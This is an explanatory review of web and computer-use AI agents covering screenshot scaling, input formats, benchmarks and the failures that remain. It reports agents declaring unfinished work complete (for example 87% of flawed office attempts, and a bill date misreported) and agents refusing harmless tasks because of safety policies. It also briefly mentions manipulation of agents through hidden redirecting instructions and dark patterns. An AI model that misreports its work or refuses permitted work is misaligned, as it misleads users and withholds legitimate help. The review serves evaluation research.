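Multiplying the coordinates also multiplies the model's errors. Suppose the harness has halved the screen's width and height, and the target is a checkbox 16 pixels wide, centred on (824, 466), so it spans 816 to 832 horizontally. If the model is 5 pixels off and answers (417, 233), the click lands at (834, 466), which is 10 pixels off and misses the checkbox. For a target w pixels wide on a screen shrunk by a factor s, the model's error has to stay below w/(2s). That is 4 pixels for this checkbox and 20 for a button 80 pixels wide.

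A high-resolution screen makes this worse. Anthropic notes that a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 screen is only about 5 pixels wide after the harness shrinks the image to 1280 by 720. For tiny targets, the company suggests enlarging the page or using the keyboard. Splitting the screenshot into tiles didn't improve its models' accuracy, and overlaying a coordinate grid didn't reliably improve it either.

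A larger image limit helps more directly. Opus 4.7 can take the 2560 by 1440 screenshot at full size, so a 5-pixel error stays at 5 pixels and the click hits the checkbox. Current Claude models can also zoom in on part of the screen at full resolution, which makes a small control easier to recognize, but they still give click coordinates for the full screenshot.

### WebFovea: the right choice and the wrong click

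Han, an independent researcher, ran into the scaling problem while building WebFovea, an agent for the WebRetriever Challenge 2026. Agents in this contest start from a given page on a live website and must find one piece of information, such as a figure in a government database. WebFovea's model, Claude Opus 4.6, receives only screenshots and short text notes, and it clicks by giving coordinates. Han used the same model in all four entries, so the differences between them come mostly from changes to the harness, along with chance variation from running on live sites.

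Han's starting code sent the model screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, which is over the model's limit, and treated the coordinates it returned as positions on the full screen. In the first complete run, none of the 1,312 clicks landed to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. A test image with six markers showed that the screenshots were being shrunk to about 1440 by 810 before they reached the model, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. Once the harness shrank the screenshots itself and scaled the coordinates back up, its error on three targets fell from between 122 and 189 pixels to between 1 and 5.

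The agent completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8, and the share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. The new version included other changes, but Han credits the scaling fix with most of the gain because misplaced clicks had kept the agent repeating steps without making progress. Anyone reading the record of a run by the old version would have thought the model couldn't reason.

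WebFovea treats each step as a round trip with four stages, any of which can break:

- Parsing turns the model's reply into an action. The model sometimes added stray formatting codes to its reply, and the harness typed them into search boxes. This happened in 15 of 305 runs. Of the 13 that Han could score, 12 failed.
- Execution carries out the action. Browsers draw some drop-down menus outside the page, so they don't appear in the screenshot, and in one task the model clicked such a menu nine times and gave up. Han added an action that sets the option directly.
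- Feedback tells the model what happened. The harness at first checked only the main page for changes. When a click worked inside an embedded page, it reported that nothing had changed, and the model abandoned an action that had succeeded.
- Observation supplies the next view. Some charts show their values only when the mouse rests on them. Adding a hover action, together with the scaling fix, solved four out of five such tasks.

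The harness makes some of these repairs by reading the page's code, which the model never receives in full. For example, the harness uses the code to find the text box under a click or to check whether an embedded page has changed. A screenshot agent can therefore depend on the page's structure as well as the screenshot.

Han's score on the contest's 100 hidden tasks rose from 31.0 to 57.0 over the four entries, enough for second place. The scaling fix was already in the first entry, so it did not contribute to that rise. Changes in the later entries included better typing, text search, clicks inside embedded pages and a higher step limit. Han attributes about 7 of the first 10 points gained to finishing more tasks before time ran out.

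Most tests of single repairs involved ten tasks or fewer, and all used the same model. Some of the faults are specific to that model and its interface. Opus 4.7, for instance, accepts a 1920 by 1080 screenshot at full size. The general point is more likely to hold for other agents, because every model's decisions pass through a harness.

Better information didn't always change what the model did. Han took ten tasks in which the agent kept repeating useless actions and added a note whenever an action had no detectable effect. The model mentioned the notes in its reasoning but carried on as before, and all ten tasks still failed. Han's harness now limits how often the agent can use certain actions.

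## Do screenshots raise scores when the rest is held fixed?

On live websites, Zheng and colleagues' SeeAct, which used screenshots, completed far more tasks than their text-only agent. The difference can't be attributed to screenshots alone, because the two agents ran on different versions of GPT-4. To measure what screenshots add, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks and change only whether it sees screenshots.

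In the experiments that come closest to holding everything else fixed, adding a screenshot to the page's text usually changes the success rate by only a few percentage points. Replacing the text with a screenshot usually lowers the success rate, often by more than half, although much of that loss seems to come from inaccurate clicks.

### Early comparisons

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) contains 910 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. Every task depends on something visual. For example, an agent may have to buy a green polo shirt when the page shows the colour but doesn't state it. The agents picked page elements by identifier, so they never had to give coordinates.

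| What the agent received | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | GPT-4 | 7.25% |
| Tree with captions | GPT-4 | 12.75% |
| Tree with captions, and a screenshot | GPT-4V | 15.05% |
| Screenshot with numbered marks, a text list of the marks, and captions | GPT-4V | 16.37% |

A separate model, BLIP-2, wrote the captions, which describe each picture on the page. Giving them to a text-only model accounts for 5.5 of the 7.8 points between the first row and the third. The score rose another 2.3 points with the screenshot, but the model changed at the same time, and with 910 tasks a difference of up to about 3 points could be due to chance.

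Numbered marks raised the score from 12.38% to 17.14% on the forum and slightly on the classified ads, but not in the shop. Koh and colleagues think the marks helped on the first two sites because those sites pack many small pictures close together, which makes it hard to match a picture to its line in the tree. Students completed 88.7% of a sample of the tasks, far more than the best agent.

*OSWorld* (2024) compared input formats on 369 desktop tasks, some of them in the Chrome browser, with a limit of 15 steps. GPT-4o allows a fairer comparison than GPT-4 because the same model could take every format. It completed 11.36% of tasks with the accessibility tree, 5.03% with the screenshot, 11.21% with both and 4.59% with numbered marks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only other model tested in all four formats, did best with marks (7.79%) and scored about 5% with each of the others.

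Agents in this test clicked by coordinates, which gave text agents an advantage because the tree listed each element's position and size. The "Search" button in the first example has its corner at (600, 40) and measures 80 by 32 pixels, so a text agent can calculate its centre as (600 + 80/2, 40 + 32/2), or (640, 56). A screenshot agent has to estimate that point from the picture, and the vision models of early 2024 were bad at this. GPT-4o's low score with screenshots alone therefore reflects poor pointing as well as any failures to recognize what was on the screen.

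### Newer models without the text

Some later models also score lower with screenshots than with the accessibility tree. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 of the OSWorld tasks. It completed 7.0% with screenshots and 15.6% with the tree. A task counted as completed if either of two attempts succeeded.

One of their examples shows how each format can fail. A privacy dialog covers a flight-booking page, and the agent has to deal with it first. The screenshot agent recognizes the dialog but clicks in the wrong places until it runs out of steps. The text agent receives the dialog's buttons in the same list as everything else, fails to detect that the dialog blocks the page, and keeps trying to use the elements behind it.

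Takeshita and colleagues solved this without a screenshot. Their program rewrites the tree to list dialogs separately, remove duplicates, and give each element's centre point instead of its corner. This cut the input to 22% of its original length and raised the success rate to 20.7%. Better-organized text can therefore supply some of the information in a screenshot, though the team wrote the program's rules specifically for the applications in the test.

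*TimeWarp* tested several formats on three kinds of website, each in six designs from different periods of the web. Google's open model Gemma-3 12B completed 18.3% of tasks with the tree and 8.8% with screenshots. Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 23.0% with the tree and 0.6% with screenshots.

The 0.6% is doubtful as a measure of the model's ability. Before further training, a model of the same family and size completed 26.2% of Bai and colleagues' live-web tasks by clicking on coordinates. The tasks were different, but a score near zero suggests a mismatch between model and harness, perhaps like the scaling fault that Han found.

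*TimeWarp* also concludes that agents that rely on visual input cope worse with redesigned websites. Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate varied by 18.8 points between the best and worst designs with marked screenshots, compared with about 8 points with text. But the evidence comes mainly from the Qwen models. Gemma's scores varied about as much with marked screenshots as with text, and by only 2.6 points with plain screenshots.

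Working from screenshots alone no longer seriously handicaps the strongest models, at least on some tasks. When given only screenshots, the best agents of late 2026 score close to the maximum on Artificial Analysis' office tasks.

### "Read More, Think More"

The most informative recent comparison is by Enomoto and colleagues, who tested a wide range of models on WorkArena L1. Its 330 tasks are ten variations each of 33 kinds of office chore. The agents could take up to 15 steps per task and selected page elements by identifier. Each model ran separately with the accessibility tree, with the full HTML and, if it accepted images, with the tree plus a screenshot. "High" and "low" in the table are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

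| Model | Tree | Tree and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8% | 59.7% (+3.9) | 73.3% (+17.5) |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1% | 55.8% (+6.7) | 57.9% (+8.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% (+1.2) | 67.0% (+14.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (high) | 45.5% | 48.5% (+3.0) | 56.7% (+11.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (low) | 28.5% | 32.7% (+4.2) | 34.5% (+6.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0% | 44.8% (−0.2) | 39.8% (−5.2) |
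| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 33.9% (+0.7) | 26.1% (−7.1) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7% | 24.8% (+2.1) | 25.5% (+2.8) |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7% | Takes no images | 38.8% (−7.9) |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4% | Takes no images | 27.6% (−18.8) |

The screenshot raised the score in seven of the eight settings where a model could use one, by 2.7 points on average across all eight. None of these gains is convincing by itself. If p₁ and p₂ are two success rates and n is the number of tasks in each condition, the 95% margin of error on their difference is roughly

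1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For GPT-5.1, which scored 55.8% and 59.7% on 330 tasks, this margin is 7.5 points, so the 3.9-point gain could easily be chance. Comparing the two runs task by task would probably narrow the margin, but the ten variations of each chore resemble one another, so the 330 tasks carry less information than 330 unrelated ones would. The best evidence that screenshots helped is that nearly all the changes go in the same direction. HTML's effect on GPT-5.1 (high) and Claude is far too large to be this kind of chance variation.

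The way a harness formats text can affect scores as much as a screenshot does. Enomoto and colleagues normally showed the tree's structure with indentation, whereas HTML uses tags. To check whether this explained HTML's advantage, they also tested the tree with tags. GPT-5.1 (high) then completed 60.0% of tasks, 4.2 points more than with the indented version. HTML was still 13.3 points better.

However, screenshots use far fewer tokens than HTML. With GPT-5.1, the tree and screenshot together took about 7,400 tokens a step, roughly an eighth of what HTML took. The screenshot provided about three quarters of HTML's gain on the low setting, but less than a quarter on the high setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a similar pattern. A developer who wants a fast, cheap agent may therefore benefit from adding the screenshot, though the margin of error applies to these comparisons too.

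### Why the best format depends on the model

The large gains from HTML came from a few kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 39 more of the 60 list-filtering tasks, which accounted for 11.8 of its 14.6-point gain. GPT-5.1 (high) completed about 29 more filtering tasks and 22 more sorting tasks. Reading charts on dashboards also improved, but GPT-5.1 got slightly worse at filling in forms. All the tasks run on one business platform, ServiceNow, so the gains may depend on something ServiceNow's tree omits from lists.

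The results for the small open model gpt-oss-20b were the opposite. It lost about 37 of the 90 catalogue-ordering tasks and 18 of the 50 form tasks, and gained almost nothing on filtering.

To find out why, Enomoto and colleagues counted actions that the browser rejected. They sorted these grounding errors by the browser's error messages, and two kinds explain much of the difference:

- "Not found" means that the model named an identifier that wasn't on the page. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b made many more of these errors, while GPT-5.1 made about as many as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash made many more on its low reasoning setting but kept them down on the high one.
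- "Intercepted" means that something else covered the element the model tried to click. These are the errors that HTML's stacking order probably helps models avoid, and they fell most among the stronger ones.

Longer input thus gives the model useful details about the layout, but also more chances to lose track and invent an identifier. A strong model, or one with more room to reason, benefits from the details and makes few additional mistakes. For a weak model, the additional mistakes outweigh the benefit.

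This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Enomoto and colleagues didn't test HTML with the overlap information removed, so they can't say how much of the gain it caused. Their count also misses an important kind of mistake, clicking the wrong button, because the browser reports no error if that button works. The analysis compares HTML with the tree, so it doesn't explain why screenshots added so little.

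Training can also change which format works best. *EntWorld* (2026) reports results from six browser-based business systems, including customer records and equipment inventories. The table gives average success rates for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B before and after it was trained on this kind of work, partly with reinforcement learning.

| What the agent received | Before training | After training |
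|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Screenshot | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Both | 22.3% | 53.7% |

Adding the screenshot to the tree lowered the score by 4.9 points before training and raised it by 18.5 points after training. Some of that change may reflect practice with the combined format, but the result still shows that a screenshot can contain useful information that a model can't use until it learns to combine picture and text.

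The gain from adding screenshots also varied widely between systems. On ZenTao, a project-management program, the trained agent completed 14.4% of tasks with the tree alone and 56.1% with the tree and screenshots. On Snipe-IT, an equipment-tracking program, screenshots added only about 4 points. *EntWorld* attributes the weak results with the tree alone to poor or inconsistent labeling of elements in older business software.

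### A result too small to settle anything

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no clear effect from adding screenshots in a small test reported in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a paper mainly about hidden instructions that lure agents away from their tasks. They wanted to give all their agents only the tree, so they checked whether screenshots would make a difference. On a copy of Google Calendar, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 runs with the tree (12.5%) and 9 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot (8.6%).

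Korgul and colleagues report no statistically significant difference, which was a reasonable basis for choosing the cheaper format but doesn't show that screenshots have no effect. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 4, so it includes both a large loss and a gain as large as GPT-5.1 (high)'s on WorkArena.

A standard formula gives the number of runs that each condition would need:

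n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 12.5% to 16.5% would take about 1,200 runs per condition, and detecting a rise from 55.8% to 59.7% would take about 2,500. These figures assume independent runs, but the result is even weaker because the roughly 105 runs per condition are repeated attempts at only three calendar tasks, each with 35 versions of the attack.

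### What these comparisons miss

When agents act by element identifier, as in the WorkArena test, the harness does some of the work that vision could do. It finds and lists the clickable elements, then clicks the one the model chooses. A screenshot can help the model choose from this list, but not act on anything missing from it. An agent that clicks by coordinates can click on a drawn map or a spreadsheet cell that has no identifier. Enomoto and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their findings hold for such agents.

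The choice of websites matters even more. Suppose a share q of tasks has an interface barrier that only vision can overcome, and an agent with vision completes a share s of them. If vision makes no difference to the other tasks, it raises the overall success rate by q × s. With q at 5% and s at 60%, the gain is 3 percentage points, which is hard to detect with 330 tasks. But for someone whose work consists of the tasks that require vision, the success rate rises from 0 to 60%.

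A benchmark on sites with good text has a q near zero, so it can't show much benefit from screenshots. VisualWebArena has the opposite bias because it contains only visual tasks. Neither benchmark measures how much screenshots would help an agent on the web as a whole. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many working websites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines because their developers never did the extra work, so agent designs often combine the accessibility tree with screenshots.

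Screenshots may also make agents easier to manipulate, which success rates don't measure. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents on pages with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. With only the tree, the agent completed 41.7% of tasks, and the dark patterns worked on it 45.0% of the time. Giving the agent a marked screenshot instead raised its success rate but also made the dark patterns work more often, probably because some of them are visual.

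Finally, the newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Those late 2026 models can work accurately from screenshots alone, so the early results are a poor guide to how much the text still helps them.

### Will websites provide something better than screenshots?

Some developers think agents shouldn't have to interpret pages designed for people. Google's Chrome team is testing WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a website declare what an agent can do there. Chrome for Developers (2026) gives the example of a tool called `filter_results`. The site's owner defines the tool in JavaScript or adds notes to an existing form, and specifies which inputs it accepts. The agent then calls the tool instead of finding and clicking through the right menu. Google says this makes agents more reliable.

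Dhruv Batra, however, argues in a talk published as AI Engineer's *Computer-use models will agentify the long tail of the web* (2026) that popular sites may offer such interfaces but most others won't. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he is co-founder and chief scientist of Yutori, which builds browser agents, according to Chain of Thought's *Most of the Web Will Never Get APIs for AI Agents*.

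Batra concedes that an agent looking for a flight should use the programming interfaces that flight-search services already provide instead of clicking through a website. But an agent checking whether a restaurant has gluten-free dishes may have to read the restaurant's website. Batra showed three restaurant sites, one with its menu as text, one with a PDF, and one with a gallery of blurry JPEG images. A restaurant that publishes its menu as photographs is unlikely to build an interface for agents.

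School districts are a similar example. A company might want to know which of the 15,000 to 20,000 districts in the United States are buying laptops. Some post scanned documents with no machine-readable text, and one releases the information only after a formal public records request. A coding agent could write a better interface for these districts, but someone would still have to give it access to their systems and approve the result. Batra expects institutions like these to change slowly, however good the software gets.

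Two of Batra's other examples are weaker. In one, a basketball score is missing from a page's initial HTML because the browser fetches it a moment later. In the other, a shop's menu greys out products that are out of stock but doesn't label them with words such as "sold out". Both cause trouble for a program that downloads a site's source code, but a text agent's harness normally reads the page after the browser has loaded it. By then the score is there as text, and the greyed-out option may carry a "disabled" label. The JPEG menu is a real interface barrier. A text agent could send it to a tool that reads images, much as Koh and colleagues used captions, but the agent would then be relying on the tool's vision.

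WebMCP's documents partly support Batra's prediction. In *Intent to Experiment*, the developers say they expect site owners to add tools for "high-value workflows", which suggests that online shops are more likely to add them than school districts. Chrome for Developers also lists limits, including that complex sites may need rewriting and that an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it offers tools. Chrome began a public trial of WebMCP with version 149. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reported in August that Firefox and Safari had not committed to the standard.

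Agents can also get a structured interface without the site owner's help. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*, built a program that converts ordinary pages into one. It works like this:

1. The program loads a page and applies fixed rules to its HTML. No language model takes part in this step.
2. It turns the content into information objects and the controls into action objects. Each object has an address, a value and links to whatever gives it context. A drop-down menu, for example, becomes an action with its list of options and the label "clothing size".
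3. The agent searches the stored objects and reads only the ones it needs.
4. To act, the agent sends an action's address. The program operates the real control, converts the changed page and reports what changed.

In one example, an agent has to find an old article in a news archive. A competing text agent receives the search form as an unlabelled box and button, so it ignores the form and presses "load more" until it runs out of turns. Web$hell keeps the form's label attached, and the agent searches for the article directly. On WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, the agent succeeded on 67.9% of tasks with Web$hell and 57.8% with the next best interface, using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for both.

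Batra's argument about slow institutions doesn't apply to Web$hell, because the school district doesn't have to do anything. But his argument about images still applies, because rules that work from HTML can't extract a dish from a photograph of a menu. Kim and colleagues' main comparison shows that one text interface is better than others, but it doesn't show that text is better than screenshots because it has no screenshot agent.

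The two sides are closer in practice than the title of Batra's talk suggests. The first version of Yutori's model took in screenshots and could only click and scroll. The newer one can also write JavaScript, for instance to fill in several form fields at once, and then uses a screenshot to check the result. Such an agent could use a site's tools where they exist and look at the page where they don't. How often it would need to look depends on q, the share of tasks that are possible only with sight. Neither Batra's examples nor Kim and colleagues' benchmarks provide an estimate of q for the web as a whole.

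## What still fails once an agent can see and click?

The strongest web agents of late 2026 still misread the screen, lose track of long jobs, stop before the last step and report unfinished work as done. Some websites also block them. They almost never fail because they can't click the right button. How much these problems matter depends on the task, and the best scores on tests published in 2026 range from 98% to under 4%.

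### Office work in a browser

The 98% comes from a study of office work that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, published in December 2026. The study tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder (Microsoft's online storage), edits the files in the browser and saves them. It receives the page only as screenshots and can't open the files any other way. It has 15 browser tools for actions such as clicking at coordinates, sending keystrokes and switching tabs. Another tool runs several actions in one call, and a final one ends the task. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the agent has to deliver a second file, and every task has a two-hour limit.

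A program with no language model in it then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. In the firm's example, the task is to fill in the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet. The program checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Artificial Analysis had meant to build a benchmark, but these scores were too close to the maximum to rank the top models. The firm tried making tasks harder until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and adding more of whatever had caused failures. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

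Most of the points these four models lost came from two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three scored at least 99.5%. Opus's overall loss of 2% equals about one task out of 52, so it must have lost roughly half the points on the two line tasks.

Misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models whose errors the firm audited. For example, an agent might read 184 as 164 and then type the wrong number into the right cell. Five models, including Opus, Terra and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The problem was nearly the reverse in early 2024, when GPT-4V could usually describe the right button but not locate it.

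Rerunning a task doesn't reliably expose such errors. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

Doing this work in the browser also costs more than doing it with code. Artificial Analysis gave the models the same briefs and files without a browser, and let them run code and view images instead. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way and cost much less. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. The firm also wrote 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files per task, and on these Terra cost about 80% less with code than in the browser. Clicking through Excel makes little sense when an agent can access the files directly, but many websites don't offer such access.

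### Tests on which agents do worse

Agents did much worse on everyday errands on live websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks across 144 sites, such as ordering food, booking an appointment or applying for a job. A person first completed each task and marked the final request that the browser sends to the site. When an agent sends the same kind of request, the test software records it and blocks it to prevent real orders. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compares the agent's run with the person's and passes or fails it. The best agent, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. There were 68 tasks that no model completed.

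*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer professional work. It hosted 23 open-source business programs, for jobs such as accounting, project management and patient administration, and reset them before every run. Of the 106 tasks, 99 involve at least two programs. The agents received both a screenshot and the page's structure as text. Each task has a list of checks on the final result, for example that a bill exists with the right date. Software makes most of these checks, and a language model judges open-ended work such as reports. No agent fully completed more than 4 of the 106 tasks (3.8%). With partial credit, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.9%.

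On desktop computers the scores are higher. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 tasks on Linux machines into 2,814 subgoals, each dependent on earlier ones. The agents work from screenshots, as many web agents do. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews the whole run to decide which subgoals the agent completed, and it agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of them. The score excludes subgoals that turned out to be impossible, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks.

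| Test | Tasks | Length | Grader | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, December 2026 | 52 in Office for the web | Limit of 120 turns for most | A program that checks the saved files | 98% of points |
| OSWorld-Pro, September 2026 | 305 on Linux desktops | 67 steps on average for the best agent | A judge model that rates each subgoal | 77.7% of tasks |
| ClawBench, April 2026 | 153 on live websites | 64 tool calls in the best agent's median success | A judge model that compares the run with a person's | 33.3% of tasks |
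| SaaS-Bench, May 2026 | 106 in business programs | Over 100 steps for 91 of the tasks | Mostly software checks on the final result | 3.8% of tasks, 43.9% of points |

The two lowest scores are also the oldest, so newer models would probably improve on them. But model age can't explain the whole spread, because Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.7% of the tasks on OSWorld-Pro and 3.8% on SaaS-Bench, the highest and lowest scores in the last three rows. The harnesses differed, but a gap that large must come mostly from the tasks and the grading.

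Other results from 2026 also suggest that long or fiddly work remains hard. A second version of ClawBench has 130 newer tasks, and in May TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard listed only one agent for it, which scored 18.5%. In December, EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* reported on a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. The benchmark tests whether agents can keep up with changing duties and follow an organization's rules, so it is more relevant to long jobs in general than to browsing.

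### Where clicking still fails

The strongest models generally click accurately, but some other current models do not. Wang and colleagues measured how often each kind of action advanced the agent's current subgoal. Clicks did so 92.5% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 39.0% for the open model Minimax M3, which sometimes missed the button when trying to close a window.

Dragging and moving the pointer are harder. These actions made progress 41.0% of the time for Opus 4.7, 74.3% for Opus 4.8, and between 57% and 67% for the GPT-5.6 models. Wang and colleagues think Anthropic probably trained Opus 4.8 specifically on pointer movements.

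These figures measure more than clicking accuracy, since an accurate click on an irrelevant menu also counts as no progress. They are also less reliable than the main scores. The judge model's agreement with the human labels was 94.3 out of 100 on whether a step completed a subgoal, but only 74.7 on whether it made progress.

### Long jobs

On SaaS-Bench, average partial credit was 65% for tasks with six or fewer checks and 27% for tasks with 18 or more. Every model Shi and colleagues examined also passed fewer of the late checks in a task than the early ones. They interpret this as a structural weakness of current agents, which lose context and fail to carry results forward.

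An early mistake can make later checks fail however well the agent remembers, so memory may not be the whole explanation. One task involves setting up a software client called Arcturus Digital as a company customer in an accounting program, then creating invoices and a payment for it. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, filled in the name of the contact person, Elena Vasquez, as well as the company's name. The program therefore created an individual customer under her name, and the agent attached all the later records to it. The check for the customer was worth 1 point out of 33, but the agent lost 10 points through the mistake because four later checks searched for the company and found nothing. Six of the nine models whose results the team lists for this task failed to create the company customer.

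Small error rates also compound over a long task, because one missed subgoal is enough to fail it. How the errors are distributed matters too. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 93.2% of the feasible subgoals but only 74.4% of the tasks, while Opus 4.8 completed fewer subgoals (86.7%) but more tasks (77.7%). Luna's missed subgoals must have been spread over more tasks.

On SaaS-Bench, agents failed checks most often because a required record or file didn't exist, and much less often because an existing record had wrong values. The agents often never reached or attempted the required operation. In programs with long catalogues, they had trouble finding items by searching and scrolling. In project-management software, they tended to repeat actions on controls that didn't respond.

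Giving such an agent more steps is unlikely to help much. On SaaS-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash used 324 steps per task and earned 23.3% of the credit, while Opus 4.7 used 175 and earned 43.9%. On ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. In a task that required setting up a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle, Gemini 3 Flash planned correctly, then sent a command in the wrong format and repeated the same mistake in 125 of its 163 turns. Strong models also waste steps. In one OSWorld-Pro run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the subgoal.

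Repeated attempts help more. On SaaS-Bench, taking the best of three attempts raised four models' partial-credit scores by about 8 points on average, so some failures are due to chance. But the grader picked the best attempt, and a user who doesn't already know the right result has no grader.

### Reporting work as done

If an agent fails but reports success, the user may not know there is still work to do, and an error such as a wrong invoice may go unnoticed. In the office study, 400 of the finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. The prompt had asked the agent to finish once it believed the work was complete.

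*WebPageBench* (2026) compared what agents reported with logs of what they had done. Four agents that used the same harness declared between 99% and 100% of their tasks done, while the logs confirmed between 70% and 79%. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, declared 99.3% of the tasks done, and the logs confirmed 70.4%. The chance that a task was really complete, given that Luna had declared it done, was therefore

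P(complete | declared done) = 0.704 / 0.993 ≈ 0.709.

Reading Luna's report should raise a user's estimate of the chance of success only from 70.4% to 70.9%, so the report is almost worthless as evidence.

A run from SaaS-Bench shows how this can happen even when the agent notices its mistake. The agent, again on Opus 4.6, had to record an expense claim as a bill dated 20 March. At step 124 it noted that the bill was dated 19 March and needed correcting, and clicked "Edit Bill". Forty-one steps later, after handling the payment, it ticked the bill off its to-do list without checking the date again. The agent's final report gave the date as 20 March, but the accounting program still had 19 March.

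Checking doesn't always help either. In the Arcturus Digital task, the agent looked up the customer's balance. The report listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, and the agent treated this as confirmation. To find the error, it would have had to check the type of customer it had created, which it hadn't identified as a possible problem.

On ClawBench, an agent had to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets through the delivery service DoorDash. It put both items in the cart, noted that they were correct and went to the checkout. But its final request lacked the cart's identifier, so the order would not have gone through.

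### Stopping before the last step

Six of the eight models on ClawBench often reached the final confirmation page but didn't submit the order or application. Zhang and colleagues call this last-mile hesitation. They also report that agents refused some harmless tasks because of safety policies.

Developers may have intended some of this caution. OpenAI's guide, for instance, has the agent ask the user just before it confirms a payment. An agent that waits for a reply fails the task if the test has nobody there to answer. Other cases don't look like caution. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in the cart of a cosmetics shop, and its run ended while it was still typing the street address.

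GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is a poor guide to what the model can do. It made a median of four tool calls per task, and in at least half of its runs the browser sent no web requests. This suggests that GPT-5.4 either gave up immediately or didn't work well with OpenClaw, the harness all eight models used.

### Redesigned and unfamiliar sites

*TimeWarp* tests whether agents can cope with website redesigns, as people usually do. It has six designs each for an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every design, so a change in the score must come from the design. Some of the older designs put the search box at the bottom of the page or leave out the table of contents in long articles. A modern one has pop-up advertisements and uses an icon instead of a labelled search button.

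Old website designs are often harder to use by sight, but their code tends to be simpler, which can make them easier for text agents. However, text agents trained on a single design became brittle when the design changed.

Training on several designs helps, but recording demonstrations for each one takes a lot of work. *TimeWarp* has people correct a written plan for each goal while using only one design. A "teacher" agent then follows the plan on all six designs, and a smaller model learns from the successful runs, including the teacher's written reasoning and notes. This raised success rates from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen-3 4B and from 0.7% to 27.0% for Llama-3.1 8B.

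The largest models seem to cope better than small ones with unfamiliar surroundings. OSWorld-Pro includes 79 tasks on less common versions of Linux and unusual desktop designs. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, the best open model in the test, completed 32.9% of these tasks, compared with 66.7% of tasks that used rarely tested applications. Opus 4.8 completed 68.4% and 78.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unusual systems (78.5%) than on the rarely tested applications (76.1%). The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers include few such systems in training because they have little commercial value.

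### How strict the grading is

The Office for the web test gave agents partial credit, while the main scores on the other three tests are all-or-nothing. On SaaS-Bench, the same runs by Opus 4.7 earn 43.9% with partial credit and 3.8% without it. The best office scores would hardly change under all-or-nothing scoring, since Opus 5.5 got full marks on 50 of the 52 tasks and would still score at least 96%. Strict scoring therefore explains little of the gap between the office tasks and SaaS-Bench.

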